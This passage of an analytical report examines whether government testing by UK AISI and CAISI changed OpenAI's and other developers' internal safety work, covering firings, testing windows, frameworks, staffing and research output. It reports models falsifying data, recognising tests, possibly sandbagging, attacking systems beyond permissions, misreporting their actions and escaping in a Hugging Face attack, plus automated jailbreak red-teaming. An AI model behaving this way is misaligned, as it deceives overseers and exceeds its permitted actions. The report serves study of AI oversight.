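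OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, according to a Wall Street Journal account republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. He denies giving confidential information to reporters.

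OpenAI defended firing the three researchers in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company accused them of violating clear policies on sensitive information and said the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in an open letter. It denied firing them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns. It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally kept employment matters private.

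The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to him. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

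Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for work, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a real confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against its critics.

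The case suggests a drawback of outside testing that the simple model of effort leaves out. Employees might reveal a secret whenever they talk to testers. Korbak said colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, the dismissals could weaken both outside assessment and the company's own safety work. But METR is a private group, and none of these accounts connects the dismissals with UK AISI or CAISI. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

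### Moves between developers and government institutes

Government institutes could reduce developers' safety staff by hiring from them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist at UK AISI. The CAISI director whom the White House forced out in April 2026 had been a researcher at Anthropic. We could confirm only these two moves, and none from an institute to a developer. The true numbers are surely higher, since ordinary job changes rarely make the news.

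Even so, moves to the institutes probably explain only a small part of any loss of safety staff across the industry. If the institutes had hired 20 safety researchers from the developers over three years, ten times the confirmed number, that would be about 5% of the 373 safety staff Olson estimated at four of the companies in 2026. If the companies had employed only half that many on average, the institutes would still have hired less than 4% of them a year.

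Recruitment by an institute could affect a small team more. If three of the 14 people in Kokotajlo's estimate had joined one, they would make up about a fifth of the departures. However, the most prominent of them went elsewhere. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

### Hiring and ordinary turnover

A company's safety effort depends on how many people it hires as well as how many leave. Kokotajlo did not say how many new AGI safety researchers OpenAI hired. If the company had hired 14 during the same months, the group would have been as large as before, though less experienced.

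Schulman, like Leike, left OpenAI for Anthropic. According to Obsolete, he moved in August 2024 and then joined Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. A count of departures would include both moves as losses, although the first added a researcher to another frontier developer.

OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. On Kokotajlo's figures, AGI safety staff would have fallen from about 3.9% of the company to 0.9% if OpenAI had hired no new safety staff, and to 1.8% if it had replaced everyone who left. Even with the same number of people, safety staff might have had more products to check and less influence over decisions.

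Worry about AI does not by itself explain who leaves, either. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, far more than the number who resigned. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's warning and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

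Researchers also change jobs often in this industry. Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage had co-written and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in October 2024. That is a loss of roughly 30% a year over five years. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people in eight months, compared with the 14 who had left by Kokotajlo's count. OpenAI's AGI safety staff therefore seem to have left unusually fast in 2024. The comparison is rough, partly because the 29 included several founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI at around the same time. Turnover among OpenAI's other researchers may have been lower, which would make the 2024 losses even more unusual.

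## How long models were tested before release

The testing window is the time between testers' first access to a model and its release. Measuring it is one way to check David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch. The same model can have several windows, because a developer's own staff can start testing during training, while a private evaluator or a government institute may get a nearly finished version shortly before launch.

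### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing (summarized in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*). At the time of the report, OpenAI was possibly within a week of releasing o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

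The comparison may exaggerate how much testing time fell. Six months was the longest that any of GPT-4's testers had, whereas the figure for the newer models comes from people who had very little time, and others may have had more. The GPT-4 figure in these accounts also doesn't separate OpenAI's staff from outsiders. But even if someone had tested o3 for a full month, the longest testing time would still have fallen by five-sixths.

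One person familiar with the work told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If testing had lasted only a few days, OpenAI would probably have released the model before anyone found those abilities.

OpenAI gave its safety team little time to test GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024, and it sent out invitations to the launch party before the team had run the tests, according to an earlier report that Windows Central cites. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI signed its first agreement with the US institute three months later, so that agreement is unlikely to have caused the rush.

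The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with, and other summaries add the Chinese company DeepSeek. A person who knew about the o3 tests said OpenAI wanted to release the technology faster because demand had grown. Nobody in these accounts said OpenAI was cutting its own tests because a government institute would run them.

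OpenAI gave outside groups only days as well. This is further evidence against the explanation that it was handing its tests over to them, because a company doing that would be expected to give them more time. But the accounts don't say whether these groups included UK AISI or the US institute, which might have had different terms.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient by automating part of it. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint that testing lasted only days, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight.

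The Decoder reported a complaint that OpenAI seemed to have stopped running fine-tuning tests on its best models. In these tests, testers train a model further on specialised data to learn how dangerous a determined person could make it. OpenAI had promised to run them for misuse such as developing biological weapons. According to The Decoder, it had done so only on older, less capable models, and the company's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

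### Why calendar days mislead

A model with a short testing period just before launch may already have been tested for months, because developers can test saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, while training continues. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, and its system card reports that the model's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded or monitored slightly more often as training progressed.

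Results from testing a checkpoint may not hold for the version that customers get. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one testers had evaluated. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also reports that the company defended using "near final" versions.

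A small update may need less testing than a new model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card for the GPT-6.1 Terra update, instead of a full card. Small updates can also distort a company's average testing time. Suppose a company releases one major model a year and tests it for 60 days. If it adds three minor updates tested for 10 days each, its average falls from 60 days to 22.5, even though it still tests the major model for 60 days.

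Counting days also leaves out how many people are testing and what they do. In an invented example, five testers spend eight weeks on a slow release, writing each test by hand at two hours per test. For a fast release, ten testers work for one week with automated tools.

| Measure | Slow release | Fast release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 56 | 7 | One-eighth as many |
| Tester-hours (eight-hour days, five days a week) | 1,600 | 400 | One-quarter as many |
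| Tests run | 800 | 40,000 | 50 times as many |

The fast release looks much worse by the first two measures and much better by the third. Which measure matters depends on the danger. Automated tests are good at checking whether a known trick for getting round a safeguard still works, since the software can try thousands of variations. They are less useful for a danger nobody has thought of, because somebody has to read what the model did and notice that it is strange. If the ten testers spend half their 400 hours reading, at three minutes per test, they can read 4,000 results, a tenth of the total.

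Real tests vary even more in size. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra only 12 times on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, but the median run took about 15 hours. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Long tests are also more likely to be interrupted by faults. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on the same network ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Repeating a run of GPT-6 Astra's median length would have taken almost two more days.

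Testing could also be measured in computing time. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours of work by a single Nvidia A100 chip. A thousand such chips would need a little over eight days, and ten thousand would need less than one. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it, so the total was larger. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for GPT-4 or o3. Its claim that automation made up for the lost days is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

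### Windows on record in 2025 and 2026

According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, a private group that tests whether models deceive people, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and for two of them it had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The three-day figure is the most exact for a 2026 model, but it covers only the tests themselves, so the period from the start of testing to launch may have been longer.

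In three days, Apollo tested the model in six environments, with 30,000 runs in one of them alone. In that environment, the model worked on a simulated research project about AI welfare and had the chance to falsify data. It did so in 17 of the first 10,000 runs. In the other 20,000, the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm AI welfare, and the model falsified nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs.

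Apollo nevertheless warned against treating the low rates as substantial evidence that the model was well behaved, because the testing window was short and because GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. More time might let evaluators build tests that are harder to recognise, but more runs of the same test would not solve the problem.

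UK AISI also reported limited testing time for GPT-6 Astra but did not give the number of days. When OpenAI published the system card, the institute was still running experiments to find out whether the model attacked outside targets only when it believed they were simulated. OpenAI released the model without the answer, which would affect how worrying the institute's results were.

Some outside testers have had more time. Two answers in the Future of Life Institute's survey were "more than two weeks," but these give the longest access that any evaluator had, so other evaluators may have had much less time.

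Government testing can also continue after launch. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and CAISI later attacked the released product to look for faults. It found an attack that took over a user's session about half the time. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how long CAISI had access before release.

The table separates the three groups of testers where the sources allow it.

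| Model and release date | Developer's own testers | Private evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to six months | Not separated from staff | Neither institute existed |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Little time | No figure | No figure |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some staff | Days for some groups | No figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (limited) | No figure | No figure | UK AISI published its results within a week; window unknown |
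| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No total; OpenAI delayed parts of the release for weeks | Apollo: three days | UK AISI: "limited" time |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | No figure | No figure | UK AISI tested a pre-release version; window unknown |

We could not confirm how many days any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI was tested before release. The series therefore covers, in effect, only OpenAI. Its early figures come from anonymous sources, and the later ones come from OpenAI's own system card.

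### System cards as a related sign

A system card published after the model's release, or never published, can also suggest that testing was hurried. It is weaker evidence than a short testing period, because a company can finish its tests and still be slow to write them up. A company can also publish on time but leave out tests it had no time to run, as OpenAI's critics suspected with o3-mini.

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on the day it released the model and later revised parts of it. On 9 September it rewrote its explanation of the alignment tests and said more about their limits. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health test, which it had run with the wrong configuration. The incorrect scores had been public for almost three weeks. With more time to test before release, OpenAI might have caught the mistake. It did list each change with a date, however,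 and a company that never corrected its cards would look more careful than it was.

We found no count of late or missing system cards that covers all six developers. Such a count would need a consistent rule for updates, since a developer might describe a new model as a minor version and publish only a short addendum.

### Limited, delayed and withheld releases in 2026

In 2026 developers held back several models because of the models' capabilities. These decisions are better evidence than the length of testing before release, since they show whether test results affected a launch.

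Anthropic's decision in April to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview was its own, according to CEPA. UK AISI's results on the model's hacking ability supported the decision, but there is no public evidence that they caused it. We could not establish whether American officials had tested the model beforehand.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. The model was rated critical for cyber abilities, which required stronger safeguards before release.

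That rating came mainly from internal tests. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and the model did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then told GPT-6 Astra to attack a browser and an operating system, without suggesting how. OpenAI reports that the model broke into the browser after 29 hours, although that version lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

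Outside results alone might not have led to the same rating. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking problems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's threshold concerns hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* credits no government institute with the finding.

OpenAI also limited who could use GPT-6 Astra. Some cybersecurity customers got the model on 3 September and other paying customers were to follow, but users of the free version and the cheapest plan got no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

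On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permissions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made it less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

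Internal results therefore drove this decision too, at least by OpenAI's account. The same Mint article mentions UK AISI's finding about unauthorised attacks, but that finding came from testing GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. None of these accounts reports a government test of GPT-6.1 Astra.

UK AISI may still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI and the institute had both tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assignment, and they got different results. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. In UK AISI's simulation, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled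 it out more clearly.

UK AISI had found a weakness that OpenAI's closest test had missed. Less than four weeks after publishing that finding, OpenAI withheld its next model for a similar fault. If UK AISI's result made OpenAI look harder for this behaviour or set a stricter standard, that would be crowding in, but OpenAI has not said that it did. The attack on Hugging Face had also given the company its own reasons to worry about models that exceed their permissions. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite UK AISI's result, so a government finding was not enough to stop a launch.

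### The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. It is unclear when testers first got the new model, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems for part of that time, so the 50 days don't measure how long the model was tested.

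*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by thezvi, lists outside evaluations by UK AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur Research in the model's system card. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, though he calls this his best guess. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement.

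TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of its new model. OpenAI said it then launched the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and required additional security checks for wider access. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after the launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI had seen them when it chose the safeguards.

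OpenAI's own tests did lead to a change before launch. The passages of the system card that thezvi quotes say the model had become less resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards, after which OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. The delay had not removed the problem, though OpenAI may have judged it less serious in the new model.

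### Whether the windows lengthened again

OpenAI's testing periods shortened sharply between GPT-4 and o3, but the record does not show a steady decline after that. In 2026 the company spent several extra weeks on the release of GPT-6 Astra and cancelled a planned launch, so it did not always put speed first.

OpenAI took longer to release its most dangerous models, but most of the added time went to its own safeguards and tests. Some outside testers remained as rushed as they had been in 2025. Apollo still had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI's time was limited too.

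OpenAI cut testing time for both staff and outsiders in the period up to April 2025, and sources blamed competitors. When it slowed down in 2026, it cited its own results. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI left the work to government testers. The US government's voluntary review of up to 30 days might have affected the timetable for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI did not mention a review when explaining the delay.

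## Safety commitments, resources and research output

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cyber risk, so its safety framework required stronger safeguards before release. Such a framework commits a company in advance to extra work if its tests turn out badly. The strength of that commitment depends on what triggers the safeguards, who decides whether they are good enough, and whether the company promises to stop if they are not.

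### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months before UK AISI opened. The policy set out levels of model ability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

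Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. Under the earlier policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but under version 2.0 it triggered only further tests and preparation. Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

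Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing to avoid rushed tests. Its latest round had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The change came two months after Anthropic's first agreement with the US institute, so the timing is also consistent with government testing displacing some of the company's own. If each round became more thorough, though, the total amount of testing may not have fallen.

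Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May it narrowed its security standard by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, in only two situations:

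- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

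Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The new promise also lapses when a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most commercial pressure to continue.

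The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether Anthropic's risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. People outside management therefore gained some authority in the same months that Anthropic weakened its promise to stop.

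Version 3.0 also added work by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and set public goals for its safety research, although Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of the goals, including one to launch a set of ambitious security research projects.

Two of the policy's four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover sabotage by AI systems and automated research. None specifically covers cyber-attacks. Yet Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, after clarifying earlier that month that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A company can therefore hold back a model that its framework would have let it release, so a weaker commitment does not prove that a company is exercising less restraint.

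### OpenAI's framework and its revisions

OpenAI originally said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high" risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that any change made in response to a rival must not increase overall risk.

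OpenAI relaxed the limit on what it could release, but said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its revised framework had stronger requirements for showing that it had sufficiently reduced a risk. It also began to publish reports on how well its safeguards worked.

The revision removed manipulation from the risks the framework covered. OpenAI said it would instead restrict political uses of its models through its terms of service and watch for violations after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later, separate document about specific regulatory obligations, included manipulation again, along with loss of control over AI systems. Manipulation's return is therefore more likely due to legal requirements than to government testing.

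OpenAI also dropped its promise to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy with the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that it had run no such tests on GPT-5.5. It had tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, which it considered enough for a model whose weights it does not release. That is reasonable unless someone steals the weights, because a thief could then fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks.

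In the same survey, OpenAI described its framework as published but still being implemented. It also had no written policy requiring it to tell an outside authority if a model exceeded the level of risk the company considered unacceptable. Government testers might therefore learn of this only if OpenAI chose to tell them or they found it themselves.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's work on stronger safeguards to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be critical for cyber risk. It did not cite a government test. We found no published text of the new framework, so we cannot tell whether OpenAI made its promises stricter.

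### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind expanded its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and its internal use of its own models. It also says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious public danger that the company has not reduced. Meta added provisions on loss of control and promised to regularly assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. But the Future of Life Institute found that both companies, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

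| Developer and version | What triggers safeguards | Who decides | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Four thresholds for ability or use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Weakened: now depends on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Ratings of "high" or "critical" | Safety Advisory Group reviews; leadership can override it; a board committee can halt a release | Weakened: "high" risk models allowed with safeguards |
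| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Critical capability levels, its term for dangerous levels of ability | Unclear who could halt a release independently of executives | Weakened or dropped |
| Meta, 2026 | Risk thresholds | Not confirmed | Weakened or dropped |
| xAI, 2026 | Risk thresholds | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a release decision | Not binding in practice |

The last two columns for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely largely on the institute's reading of their frameworks. Its index does not cover Microsoft.

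Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, went further and said companies were planning to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too strong for Anthropic, whose policy still requires it to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, but Russell is right that the company no longer makes adequate safeguards an unconditional requirement.

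### Computing power, money and staff

According to Fortune, OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company acquired more.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer that publicly promised safety resources and then reportedly failed to provide them. It closed the team before signing its first agreement with the US institute, so government testing is an unlikely cause.

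OpenAI has more recently increased the computing power it uses for safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, it required new monitoring during its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The monitoring therefore makes up about a sixth of each run's new total. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. This is a large amount of computing power for safety, but it is used to supervise models during training, whereas Superalignment was meant to find new ways of controlling them. The 20% also has a different base from the percentage OpenAI promised in 2023, so it is not evidence that the company finally kept that promise.

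Some of the companies' safety money goes to outside researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI had created for independent research. Google DeepMind has its own research fund, which distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI's contribution is a direct financial link between a developer and a government institute, but it does not add to OpenAI's internal safety work because it pays outside researchers. Without UK AISI, OpenAI might have given the money to other researchers or not spent it on safety at all.

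The staffing figures are too old to show how companies responded to most government testing. Google DeepMind and Microsoft reported growth, and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how many staff OpenAI had lost, but these figures all end by August 2024, when the US institute signed its first agreements.

Estimates for the whole field also have gaps. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds up staff organisation by organisation, and its author had put the field at about 400 people in 2022. A reader objected that dozens of organisations were missing. Within a company, counting by named team similarly leaves out people who do safety work in product groups.

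### Published safety research

The Future of Life Institute counts publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned models. The count includes tests of dangerous abilities and research on how models work internally, but not system cards or papers about factual errors.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
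| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's annual research output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell by about a third. OpenAI's rose sharply in 2024 and then fell by a quarter. The total for all five companies rose from 22 publications in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and stayed at 39 in 2025. They published another 23 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 55 a year.

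Most of the changes at individual companies are small enough that they could easily be chance. A company that averages ten papers a year, published at random times, will often have an annual count three above or below that average. OpenAI's count fell from 12 papers to 9 and Google DeepMind's from 13 to 9, which are changes of about that size. Anthropic's rise from 7 to 20 is harder to explain by chance.

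Papers also appear well after the work behind them, so a cut in staff can take a year or more to reduce a company's paper count. OpenAI's count rose from 2 to 12 in the same year that it closed its Superalignment team and lost many of its AGI safety researchers. Some of those papers may have come from people who had already left.

Miles Brundage and Kokotajlo both complained about limits on what OpenAI researchers could publish, so OpenAI's count may understate the research it did. In December 2025 the company started a blog for safety work in progress, but a count made up almost entirely of papers would miss many short posts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled the list for the period to July 2025. The institute added later work and may have used slightly different criteria.

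### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than research. The table compares overall grades in the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), with those in two later editions. Numerical scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | +0.53 |
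| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C+ | C (2.28) | +0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C | C (2.01) | +0.46 |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D | D+ (1.32) | +0.67 |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D | F (0.65) | −0.10 |

Four of the five companies scored higher in 2026 than in 2024, and OpenAI improved the most despite its recent drop. xAI scored lower. It did not respond to the survey, so reviewers had less evidence in its favour, but they also found no sign that it had a meaningful safety team.

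About three-fifths of OpenAI's improvement between 2024 and summer 2026 came from two subjects that mainly measure what a company discloses or promises. The overall score is an average of six subject grades. OpenAI's grade for sharing information rose from D- to B-, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from D- to C+. On the institute's scale, these are gains of 2.0 and 1.6 points, out of a total gain of about 5.9 points across all six subjects.

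The institute's risk assessment grades are a closer measure of internal safety effort, because they cover the tests a company carries out. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Meta at D+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rose from C to C+ and xAI from F to D-. No company moved more than one step. These grades are weak evidence of a large rise or fall in the quality of testing, although reviewers may have expected more of companies in 2026 because the models had become more dangerous.

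Half of the index's risk assessment indicators concern outsiders, including whether independent experts test a model before release. A company can therefore improve its risk assessment grade by giving UK AISI access, even if its own staff do no additional work. This has little effect on the overall score, since a full letter grade in one subject adds only about 0.17. But the index is still a poor way to find out whether outside testing replaced internal testing, because it gives credit for both.

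The panel's membership and some of the indicators also changed between editions, so a difference of a few tenths of a point may be due as much to those changes as to anything a company did.

### AI systems that do safety research

Staff numbers are becoming a less useful measure of safety effort because AI systems now do some of the work. OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects in the Future of Life Institute survey and uses one of its most capable models to watch its internal coding agents for misbehaviour. Anthropic plans to collect records of all its critical development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

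Counting only staff can make it look as if a company has made a large cut in safety effort when its team is doing more research. For example, 20 safety researchers who each run two experiments a week run 40 in total. If the company moves eight of them to product work and gives AI agents to the other 12, who can then each run ten a week, staff numbers fall by 40% but the number of experiments triples to 120.

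The number of experiments can also overstate a team's gains. If each of the 12 people has time to check only five results properly each week, the team can rely on 60 experiments a week, a 50% increase rather than a tripling. Checking matters more when an AI system does the research. Anthropic warns that such systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments while also being able to deceive people and tamper with evidence.

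Automation also speeds up other research. If AI agents triple a company's safety research but make its models improve ten times as fast, the safety team will produce more and still fall further behind. To judge whether safety effort had kept up, outsiders would need to know how much computing power the company gives to its safety agents and to the agents that build new models, and how many people check the safety results. We found no developer that publishes these figures.

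## Other causes that moved at the same time

Between 2023 and 2026, the developers also faced stronger competition, new laws and several serious accidents, and their models became far more capable. Any of these could explain changes in safety work that happened as government testing expanded. But each can only explain changes that came after it, at companies it affected. For example, the accidents of July 2026 cannot explain why OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024.

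| Cause | Main dates | Developers affected | Likely effect on safety effort | Who named it as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Throughout, stronger from early 2025 | All six; best documented at OpenAI | Less time for tests, more money for staff | People familiar with OpenAI's testing |
| US federal policy | January 2025 and June 2026 | All six | Down, then up | We could not confirm a statement |
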